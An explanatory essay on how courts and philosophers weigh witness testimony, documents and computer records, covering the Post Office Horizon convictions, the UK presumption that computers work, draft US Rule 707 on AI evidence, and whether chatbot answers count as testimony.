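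In a trial, the opposing side's lawyer tests a witness's testimony through a formal procedure called cross-examination. The witness has usually sworn to tell the truth and faces penalties for lying. The lawyer can ask what an ambiguous phrase meant or how the witness knows something, and can confront the witness with an e-mail that contradicts the testimony.

Asking how a witness knows was especially useful in *Jaffe*, where questioning gave the judge two pieces of information she could not have got by rereading the note. First, Monarch's finance director, Christopher Bennett, was certain that Meyohas had told no lie, but under questioning he said he did not remember the words. He was sure because he would have felt "really uncomfortable" at a lie and would have remembered the feeling. That is an inference about his own character, and Wirecard's lawyers replied that a man who thinks of himself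 as honest is unlikely to store a memory of sitting silently through a lie. Second, when Meyohas was asked how he would have described the investors, he used phrases very close to those in the note, which helped the judge see how Hilz could have been mistaken without anyone lying.

Questioning cannot recover a lost memory. A lawyer's leading question may plant a false detail, as the word "smashed" did, and someone who sincerely believes a false memory may still seem credible after hours of cross-examination. A witness's manner is also a poor guide to reliability. Cockerill found a former Wirecard finance chief the least satisfactory witness of all, although he looked her in the eye and answered fluently with decisive gestures. Cross-examination is probably better at revealing why people believe something happened than whether it did.

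### Hearsay and the trust in routine records

The hearsay rule follows from the value of questioning witnesses. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that what was stated is true. Suppose a neighbour testifies that the volunteer told him the cash was £250 short. If a party uses this to prove the shortage, it is hearsay, because the lawyers can question the neighbour but not the volunteer, who counted the money. If the only issue is whether the volunteer had complained by Saturday evening, it is not hearsay, because the neighbour heard the complaint himself.

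American courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. In England, Parliament abolished the exclusion for civil cases in 1995 and left judges to decide how much weight hearsay deserves, so Hilz's note was admissible without a special rule. English criminal courts still restrict hearsay.

The hearsay rule, applied strictly, would keep out most of the paperwork of any large organisation, because a dozen people may have contributed to one invoice and none of them will remember it. Rule 803(6) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence therefore makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. Someone who knows the record-keeping system must confirm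 all this in court or in a written certificate. The judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or the way staff prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

The drafters trusted such records because organisations check them systematically, regular work produces habits of precision, the business itself relies on the figures, and employees have a duty to get them right. These reasons hold better for some records than for others. A bank statement goes to a customer who will complain if it is wrong. But Panko found that people rarely inspect spreadsheets in detail, and the ventilation spreadsheet in Edinburgh was a working document that a whole project relied on for years. An opponent would have a good argument under the rule's last condition against a spreadsheet that nobody had ever checked, but would first have to discover that it had not been checked.

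Courts also distrust records that people make with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v Hoffman* (1943), a railway company wanted to use an accident report by its train driver, who had died before the trial. The company took such reports routinely, but the Supreme Court refused to treat this one as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains. The driver and his employer also had an interest in blaming somebody else.

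The preference for documents also lapses when the information in them comes from an outsider with no duty to be accurate. In *Johnson v Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a police officer's report of a collision because the officer had not seen it and had written down what bystanders told him. His duty to report carefully did not extend to them.

In American criminal trials, the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses also limits when documents can replace testimony. The Supreme Court held in *Melendez-Diaz v Massachusetts* (2009) that prosecutors could not prove a substance was cocaine with laboratory certificates alone. The certificates were prepared for use at trial, so the defence was entitled to question the analysts who prepared them.

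A missing record can also be evidence. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* notes that an English judge may draw a conclusion from the absence of a document that would probably exist if a witness's story were true. Suppose the school's staff are meant to file a signed slip whenever someone returns change to the safe. If there is no slip for the day of the fair, that counts against the parent, but less so if the staff often forget to file one.

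### The testimony inside documents

The bystanders' statements in *Johnson v Lutz* were still testimony after the officer wrote them down. Most of the documents that people contrast with witnesses also contain testimony. Minutes contain the secretary's account of what people said, and a stock list contains a clerk's statement that there were 100 chairs. Hilz's note had several layers of testimony, since he was reporting in German what he had understood Meyohas to say in English. American courts require an exception to the hearsay rule for each layer.

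When a person supplied a document's content, choosing between the document and a witness means choosing between two statements, one written early and the other given later, usually aloud. Sometimes both come from the same person. An IOU or a share register, by contrast, can create what it describes, and a freezer's temperature log may contain readings that no person typed. Courts have sometimes presumed that the computer producing such readings was working.

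The author of a statement written soon after an event has forgotten less than a witness testifying later, and often did not know there would be a dispute, so had no reason to slant the account. Later testimony can include facts that the witness did not know or think worth writing down at the time, and the witness can answer questions. But a witness who has just reread the early statement may be repeating it, in which case the testimony adds little evidence.

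Jennifer Thompson's case shows how useful an early statement can be when somebody keeps the exact words. Her "I think this is the guy" was as much testimony as what she later told the jury, and it was a better guide to how well she had recognised the man. The £431 in the school's spreadsheet is also testimony, since it is the volunteer's statement of what she counted on the afternoon of the fair. The head teacher has not yet asked the volunteer what was in the tin, and has been weighing the figure against the parent's word as if only the parent's word came from a person.

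## How courts treat computer records and AI output

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most local post offices, of theft, fraud or false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, which "turned out not to be operating properly", according to the Law Gazette. Many sub-postmasters said that no money was missing, but the courts accepted Horizon's figures.

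### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

ICL, a British company that Fujitsu owned, built Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these records to calculate how much money a branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the staff counted the branch's money. If there was less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

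In October 2015, a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland recorded the arrival of a pouch containing £8,000. The screen did not move on, so she pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded four pouches. It then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, creating a shortfall of £24,000 although nobody had taken any money. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 such duplicates in 88 branches over about five years. Most had already been corrected, because the Post Office had its own record of the pouches it sent out.

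Other faults were harder for a branch to notice. At the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, a terminal failed to show a transfer that staff had already accepted on another terminal, so they accepted it again. In 2010, a different bug affected about 60 branches. It removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the central accounts, which the sub-postmaster could not see.

### Why sub-postmasters could not disprove the shortfalls

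The sub-postmasters' contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated nearly every shortfall as such a loss. To start the next accounting period, a sub-postmaster had to confirm the accounts and either pay the shortfall or agree to owe it. Some who could not pay confirmed that the missing cash was in the branch. That is false accounting, so the Post Office could prosecute them even when it had no evidence of theft.

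Sub-postmasters could print lists of recent transactions, but Fujitsu kept the error logs and the full transaction data. Its engineers could also add transactions to a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Post Office helpline staff told many people who rang about a shortfall that nobody else was having problems. This was false, but callers had no way of finding out about other branches.

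Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls in his accounts. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court held that, because he had signed the accounts, he had to show they were wrong. He could not do so, and the order to pay about £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him.

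Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's error records but did not get them, and the court refused to stop the case over this. Three days before the trial began, a Post Office lawyer received a Fujitsu engineer's description of that year's bug, but the defence never received it. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

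### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Staff from both organisations had met shortly before Misra's trial to discuss the same bug. Their notes list the risks of branches learning about it, including a loss of confidence in Horizon and an effect on court cases where sub-postmasters were disputing its data.

In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that a Fujitsu engineer had known of bugs in Horizon and not mentioned them in expert evidence for its prosecutions. Clarke thought this had destroyed the engineer's credibility as a witness. The following month he warned of a reported instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon problems. The Post Office did not give Clarke's July advice to the people it had convicted until November 2020.

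Sir Wyn Williams's first report from the public inquiry, published in July 2025, found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Some employees knew more about the faults than others, and a manager could repeat that Horizon was "robust" without having seen a bug report. But the organisation as a whole had information that the defendants lacked.

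### How the convictions came undone

The sub-postmasters eventually got the technical evidence through a civil claim brought by Alan Bates and 554 others. The claim gave them access to Fujitsu's error records and to paid experts who could interpret them. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. He found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in it and its 2010 replacement had been capable of causing false shortfalls.

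In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and upheld three in which it thought Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution's case. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. It also held that the failures of investigation and disclosure made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court".

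Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. The Act covered cases brought by the Post Office and public prosecutors, but other bodies had also brought cases. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and campaigners were still complaining in July 2026 about delays in reviewing those cases.

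Some sub-postmasters had used an earlier accounting program called Capture, which ran on separate computers in the 1990s. Lord Beamish, who helped to expose its faults, told the House of Lords that the program was wrong and relied on floppy disks that became corrupted (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He said fewer than 30 Capture convictions were under review. The government had agreed to pay compensation, but the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. The woman in that case had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

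### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English criminal courts could admit a statement in a computer-produced document only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly and that nobody had misused it. A fault did not matter if it could not have affected the document.

The Post Office wanted this rule changed. In July 1995, according to the Law Gazette, the head of its criminal law division wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and proposing a presumption that the machine was in working order. The official also mentioned that prosecutions of sub-postmasters might depend on computerised accounts.

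The commission recommended repeal in 1997, partly because section 69 did not address mistakes in the data people typed in, and because proving that a large system had worked properly was becoming harder. It also relied on the legal scholar Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from wrong data. That view was too optimistic, since Panko's spreadsheet studies show that people readily overlook wrong formulas because the results look normal, and Horizon's duplicated pouches looked like ordinary deliveries.

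Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly, as they had long presumed of mechanical devices such as traffic lights. The presumption is rebuttable, so a court drops it if there is enough evidence that the computer was not working correctly. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it need not prove that the computer worked until the defence points to a sign that it did not.

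Those signs are mostly in error logs, records of software changes and complaints from other users. The party relying on the computer usually has these or can get them from its supplier. The defendant may have only a printout and a memory of the day, so the person with the least access to the system has to point to those signs first.

The presumption can also mislead when a prosecutor has picked out a case because of the computer's figure, since software that is rarely wrong overall can still be wrong in many of the cases picked. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce an account every month, or 144,000 accounts a year, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one account out of 5,000. That makes about 29 false shortfalls a year. Suppose also that theft by sub-postmasters causes 60 large shortfalls a year, and that there are no other causes. Then 99.98 percent of accounts are free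 of these software errors, but 29 of the 89 large shortfalls, about a third, are false.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a court cannot work out how often a shortfall means theft from the computer's failure rate alone. In the 2019 trial, the Post Office's expert compared the known bugs with about three million monthly accounts and concluded that the bugs could explain very little of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected that analysis. The claimants were not a random sample of branches, because they had come to court over their shortfalls.

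### The argument over reform

In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed to the government that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known bugs, the results of its security and quality audits, and evidence of how its owner handled error reports and software changes. The court could go on presuming that the computer had worked unless this material gave reason for doubt. In that case, the party relying on the record would have to prove that the faults had not affected it.

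The government took no action on the proposal then. On 21 January 2025 it opened a 12-week call for evidence, announced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025). The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, criticised a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. But in the same announcement the ministry blamed the Post Office injustice on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and pointed out that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. It also feared that having to prove every device worked would slow trials, because fraud cases can involve thousands of digital documents.

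Good evidence supports the ministry's view of the cause. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because of failures of investigation and disclosure. Section 69 was also not much of an obstacle to computer evidence, since the House of Lords had held in *R v Shephard* (1993) that a store detective's evidence about the tills was enough to satisfy it. A Fujitsu employee's statement for the 2019 trial repeated section 69's old wording almost exactly, asserting that any fault had not affected the data. Fraser found that the company had been using a standard form. The Capture prosecutions also support the ministry's view, because section 69 was still in force in 1998 when a jury convicted Patricia Owen, the woman in the first Capture appeal. Her lawyers had obtained a critical report from a computer expert, but the expert never testified.

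This argument works against bringing back section 69, which few reformers want, but it is much weaker against the 2020 proposal, which would require disclosure at the stage where the Post Office failed to provide it. The presumption also made that failure easier, because prosecutors who assume a system is sound have little reason to look for bugs, and defendants cannot request a report on a bug they do not know about. Under the proposal, a dishonest party could still hide its error log, but only by breaking a specific duty. The Ministry of Justice acknowledged that changing the presumption could leave defendants better equipped to question computer evidence.

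The ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and excluding whatever a device has "merely captured or recorded", such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer whom the Law Gazette interviewed, doubted that courts could easily draw this line, because even simple devices may contain software. Horizon's balance was a calculation, for example, but the four pouches at Dalmellington were, on their face, recorded events, so a law that exempted recorded events could exempt the false entries.

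By March 2026 the government had still not changed the presumption. When the Lords debated Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment on computer evidence that month, Beamish said ministers seemed to have put the consultation in the "too hard to deal with" category. Other peers welcomed a more limited plan that the minister had discussed with them. The plan appears to have involved the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases, because one peer asked her to extend it to the civil rules. The same peer complained that the presumption would remain. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system.

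Unless Parliament or the courts have changed the rule since that debate, a defendant in December 2026 still has to find some evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that its computer worked.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts have no equivalent debate about ordinary computer records. They generally admit such records under the business-records exception to the hearsay rule, or with a certificate that the system produces accurate results. They have recently debated AI output used in place of an expert's opinion, such as a program's conclusion that two faces match.

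If an expert witness relies on such a program, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. Before the jury hears the expert, the party offering the testimony must persuade the judge that it more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. For a face match, the judge might ask whether the photograph was clear enough, how often the program makes mistakes with similar photographs, and whether the operator used it correctly.

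But a party may offer the same output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Judge Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

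Bellin proposes to fill this gap with the hearsay rule. The committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. It therefore based its draft Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, on the law on experts. The draft covered "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Such evidence would have had to meet Rule 702's four conditions if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", presumably so that parties would not have to prove how devices such as thermometers work.

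The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that the term "machine-generated" covered technology that was not AI, and predicted that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others worried that the rule would let lawyers use AI output without paying for an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

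Critics also called the instrument exemption vague. A modern breath-testing machine, for example, looks like a simple instrument but depends on software. A submission in the testimony packet that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for a January hearing objected to the four conditions themselves, arguing that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of models and algorithms. The committee kept the conditions because separate standards would subject the same output to different tests depending on whether it came with an expert witness.

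The committee's staff redrafted the rule to address some of these complaints, and in May 2026 the members preferred the version in the right-hand column.

| | Published draft, August 2025 | Preferred redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | Product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Conditions | Refers to the four in Rule 702 | Writes them out |
| Expert to show reliability | Not required | Required except in "exceptional circumstances" |
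| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that judges may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the explanatory note | In the rule |

The redraft's explanatory note says a judge should usually exclude output from a system whose reasoning nobody can explain, but could admit it if an expert described how the developers trained the system and studies showed a low error rate. The note also tells judges to consider whether the other side and independent testers have access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result.

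Those questions would have helped Seema Misra, but the rule itself probably would not have. Horizon was not AI in the ordinary sense, and a branch balance comes from adding and subtracting transactions, which would not normally require an expert's opinion. An American defendant in her position would have had to show that the Post Office's business records were untrustworthy, and would have had the same difficulty getting the error logs.

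The main disagreement was over whether the problem existed yet. The Justice Department said it had not arisen and judges could handle it with their existing powers. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents might not need an expert, but thought a program's conclusions about patterns or relationships in those contents should meet the reliability test.

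The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, AI-made recordings or documents that a party presents as genuine. This rule concerns authenticity, whereas Rule 707 concerns reliability. Someone alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The Justice Department's representative asked how anyone could take the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. The sub-postmasters had much the same problem with bugs. The committee's reporter, who drafts its rules, answered that other signs might be enough, such as the device the item was found on. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge.

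On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send Rule 707 forward or publish the redraft for comment until it had heard from technical experts and trial lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled the discussion for its 15 October meeting, according to LexVisio (2026), a directory of expert witnesses. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a group of civil defence lawyers, shows that the agenda included whether either rule was necessary.

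By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. That is not a formal decision to abandon it, but Rule 707 remains a draft. If a police officer offers to tell a jury about a chatbot's output, the defence has to object under general rules that were not written for chatbots.

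## Whether an AI answer is testimony, a document or an instrument reading

The American judges who drafted Rule 707 had to decide what AI output resembles before they could decide how to test it. Philosophers are arguing over the same question. It also matters outside court, because people trust each kind of source for a different reason and check it in a different way.

If the head teacher doubts the parent, she can ask how the parent knows. If she doubts a letter, she can find out who wrote it, when, and from what information. If she doubts the thermometer in the school freezer, she can put a second one beside it. These checks don't transfer well between sources, since a thermometer can't give reasons. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models often replace traditional search and frequently generate personal and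 specialised advice. Many people therefore now need to know which check suits an AI answer.

### Why people can believe what others tell them

Suppose a stranger tells a visitor that the museum closes at five. The visitor believes it, and probably knows it, without having seen anyone lock the door. According to reductionism, ordinary evidence that people usually get such things right justifies the belief. David Hume held this view in the eighteenth century. Rebus Community's textbook chapter *Social Epistemology* quotes his remark that our confidence in testimony comes from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and of how well facts usually match reports.

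Anti-reductionists reply that nobody has observed enough to justify trusting testimony on that basis. Children believe thousands of statements before they can test any, and adults have checked very little of what they believe about history or medicine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists both points as arguments against requiring evidence that testimony is reliable, and lists speakers' ability to deceive as an argument for requiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that, for anti-reductionists, testimony justifies belief in its own right. On this view, a listener may accept testimony unless there is reason to doubt it.

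Reductionism is the easier view to apply to AI because it requires a good record on similar questions, whether the source is a person or a program, so a reductionist need not settle whether an AI answer is testimony. Anti-reductionists tend to stress people's membership of a community that shares knowledge, and it is unclear whether a program could belong to one.

On the assurance view, as the philosopher Philip Nickel describes it, people can gain knowledge from others because telling someone something assures them that it is true. A friend who says that the museum closes at five takes some responsibility for that claim, and the visitor can complain if the doors are locked at half past four. A common objection is that an eavesdropper at the next table receives no assurance but seems to learn the closing time just as well. If the assurance view is right, an AI answer can't give a user the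 assurance that a friend gives unless some person or company takes responsibility for that particular answer.

Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that listeners learn from a speaker's words rather than the speaker's beliefs. In her best-known example, a schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. She doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but her pupils seem to come to know it from her. Lackey concludes that a statement has to be reliable for listeners to learn from it, whether or not the speaker believes it.

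This seems to let AI answers count as testimony, since nobody would have to show that a language model believes anything. But Lackey herself counts only persons as testifiers, because they have intentions, desires and goals. Freiman and Miller report a challenge from the philosopher Billy Wheeler, who asks why instruments can't testify if testifying requires neither belief nor knowledge.

The teacher's words, though, are reliable for reasons that don't apply to an AI model. She understands the textbook, has decided to follow it, and would probably notice a misprint that turned a sentence into nonsense. The reliability of a model's answers depends on its training and the documents it retrieves, and somebody has to measure it for each kind of question. Lackey's account removes one objection to learning from AI, but it gives no evidence that any particular answer is reliable.

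### Quasi-testimony and technology-based belief

Freiman and Miller proposed a middle category, quasi-testimony, two years before the release of ChatGPT. A machine's output is quasi-testimony if it consists of words or something people read like words, its designers made it resemble testimony closely enough, and it conforms to a standard like the one that would apply to a person saying the same thing. An automated gate announcement and the date stamp on a photograph qualify, but a heart trace does not because it isn't linguistic.

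Wheeler had set a stricter test, which requires the machine to be capable of insincerity. Some machines might pass. An engineer told Freiman and Miller that a call centre's recording may give callers a false place in the queue because its designers think the false number will keep them waiting. The automated gate announcement would fail the test, even though passengers learn the gate from it just as they would from an employee.

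Freiman and Miller also listed four differences between machines and human speakers, and said they would have to rethink the idea if technology removed these differences. Machines were not playful, kept to scripts, made different kinds of mistakes, and had no moral worth. Language models can now joke and change the subject without a script. Their mistakes have changed too. In one of Freiman and Miller's examples, a computer charged a driver US$81 billion for a tank of petrol, a mistake any human clerk would have noticed. A hallucination is plausible by definition, so readers are much less able to catch it by noticing that something is absurd.

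The definition fits a chatbot less well than it fits a gate announcement. An airport can easily state the standard its announcements must meet, which is that they give the right gate. A chatbot may write a poem, a guess and a drug dose within a few minutes, and the reader has to work out which standard applies to each.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that beliefs people get from the sentences of a non-human source are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based, and calls them "technology-based". Philosophers' accounts of instruments cover reading signs such as a fuel gauge, and whether the gauge and the driver's eyesight are reliable, but not the content of sentences. Accounts of testimony do cover that content, but they assume a speaker who has intentions, can deserve blame and can be an object of trust.

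This describes the situation accurately, but Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that it is only a rough sketch because it doesn't explain when a technology-based belief is justified. If someone asks a chatbot about a safe dose of a medicine, the description gives them a name for the resulting belief but doesn't help them decide whether to hold it.

### An AI answer as a document

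Because language models learn from documents, their answers can seem like a new way of consulting a library. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* quotes a proposal by Eunice Yiu and her collaborators to think of chatbots as "cultural technologies" comparable to writing, print and libraries. Ted Mark, a philosopher at Loyola Marymount University, develops a similar idea in a conference abstract published by UC Irvine (2026). He treats an AI answer as an indirect report of what some speaker would say. His conditions for believing it include that the speaker is an authority on the subject and has actually made the claim, and that the model reports the speaker reliably.

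People often rely on someone who only passes on a message. Freiman and Miller imagine a constable who asks a paperboy how his wife is. The question is passed through two more people to the wife, and the reply, "She's fine", comes back the same way. The paperboy doesn't know whether she is fine and is responsible only for relaying the message accurately.

But the paperboy's message has a known sender. When a model generates an answer from its training alone, the user usually can't tell who made the claim, or whether anyone did. Freiman also denies that the answer is joint testimony from everyone who wrote the training texts, because they did not intend to tell the user anything. He adds that calling it joint testimony would hide the responsibility of the people and institutions that built the system.

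Mark's conditions are much easier to check when the system quotes a page and links to it, but then the reader can rely on the page itself. A saved chat may be an authentic record of what the system produced on a certain day, but that doesn't make the answer true.

### Reading an answer like a clock

Iizuka classifies beliefs by what the reader does with the output. A reader who sees "the 39th president was Jimmy Carter" and believes exactly that treats the source as a testifier, while one who uses the output as a clue to something else treats it as an instrument. Suppose someone keeps her clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late. When it shows 1:55, she knows the time is about 1:45. The clock is always wrong, but it is stable, and an instrument only needs to be stable. She couldn't tell the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

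Iizuka used ChatGPT's translations into Japanese in a similar way. ChatGPT often mistranslated the philosophical term "reliabilism", but the mistakes followed a pattern, so a reader could learn to correct them. Treating a person this way might be rude, and few people would put up with the repeated questions needed to learn their quirks. Users can test a chatbot as often as they like and share what they find.

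The method has limits, however. Iizuka already knew the correct Japanese term, and a reader who did not could not have corrected the translation. The method also depends on the quirks staying the same, and companies often change their models.

For answers that readers take at face value, Iizuka calculates how much their own judgement could help. Let *a* be the share of the AI's statements that are true. Let *b* be the chance that the reader judges a statement correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then:

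probability that an accepted statement is true = *ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, then out of every hundred statements the reader accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones. So 93 percent of what she accepts is true, although the source is right only 60 percent of the time.

Iizuka admits that nobody yet knew how good readers are at telling true statements from false ones. The formula also uses one number for both accepting truths and rejecting falsehoods, though rejecting may be much harder when the falsehoods are well written. If the reader still accepts 54 true statements but catches only 10 of the 40 false ones, just 64 percent of what she accepts is true, which is hardly better than if she believed everything.

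### Why the usual ways of judging a source work badly

Magnus gives reasons to expect that readers will miss many of the false statements. Expert-sounding prose is normally some evidence of knowledge, because people tend to learn a field's facts along with its vocabulary. A language model can produce the style without the facts. Readers can still reject an absurd answer, such as when ChatGPT told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though two of the three names don't match. But a plausible answer deserves less trust than expert-sounding prose usually does, because the same confident wording may express a guess.

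People also commonly test a source on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. This works fairly well with a human expert, since it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the listener's did. But ChatGPT could describe a much-discussed argument about risk in science quite well and then, in the same conversation, get the related but obscure James–Rudner–Douglas thesis badly wrong.

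A chatbot is harder to calibrate than early thermometers, which scientists could correct by comparing them with one another. Magnus points out that a chatbot's accuracy depends on the topic, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, and that engineers may alter the model between uses. A single error rate for "ChatGPT" would therefore be a poor guide to how reliable a particular answer is.

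Magnus's examples come from 2023 models. Many current systems can search for sources and link to them, so readers can check answers in a way his conversations didn't allow. His broader claim, that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models only discourse and not the world, is also open to doubt. He discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training mixes such games with everything else people write. That could make its representation of the board less reliable, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has none. Either way, it is still difficult to find an error rate for one's own question.

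### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, in which asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire without understanding that this means leaving has not really asserted it. They add the widely held view that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. If that view is right, a machine can't take on the commitment, and its sentences are not testimony.

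Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things but doesn't understand that anything red is coloured and not green. A person who vouches for the parrot, or for an AI system, turns its output into a claim that somebody has to defend. This person need not understand how the system works. It may be enough that they have a record of sound judgement and have watched it perform reliably over time. If the claim proves false, "the machine said so" may excuse the person but does not justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady think that people can only ever "plaster over" the gap between the output and a claim, because a community may later decide that it was wrong to accept the vouching.

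The parrot is a problem for the strongest version of Sparrow and Flenady's argument. Its squawk is evidence of something red to anyone who has noticed that it squawks only at red things, even if nobody vouches for the bird. Tree rings are evidence of a tree's age in the same way. Sparrow and Flenady would answer that the observer is then responsible for the conclusion. That is true, but it means that output nobody vouches for can still be evidence, and that what it lacks is accountability.

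In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a related conclusion from two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. Language models that have had only their first round of training fail the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix that, but the models still can't be sanctioned in the relevant sense. Butlin and Viebahn also note that people can use AI to make assertions by proxy. If the head teacher sends the governors an AI summary of the fair under her own name, she is the one asserting what it contains.

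### Passing off AI text as one's own

TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, mainly criticizes people who share AI text as if they had written it. When people state something publicly, they stake some of their reputation on it, and others learn whom to believe about what. Readers can ask them what they meant and which possibilities they rejected, and can trace a claim to its origin. If Carol tells David that Alice is a liar, and Bob tells him that she is a cheat, David needs to know whether both are relying on Eve. AI text presented as a person's own view makes this tracing much harder. TsviBT adds that the objection would hold even if language models had minds, because the text would still not be the testimony of the person who posted it.

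One commenter replied that recent models are more reliable than most people, mainly because most people are not very reliable. The commenter thought people should simply check dubious sources, whether human or not. A chatbot can at least reply to a reader's questions, unlike a book or a dead person. The commenter's evidence for the comparison was stories about friends and relatives, which can't establish how accurate models or people are.

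Much of TsviBT's argument concerns accountability, so it holds even if the commenter is right about accuracy. The comparison also depends on the question. A model may well know more chemistry than most parents at the school. But unlike a model's guess, the volunteer's imperfect memory of what was in the cake stall's tin is evidence, because the volunteer was at the fair.

It matters who is speaking when readers can't check a claim for themselves. Another commenter illustrated this with two examples. If someone posts a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers, readers can verify it, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system found it. But Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses are worthless if an AI system made them up.

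### Treating an AI system as if it were a witness

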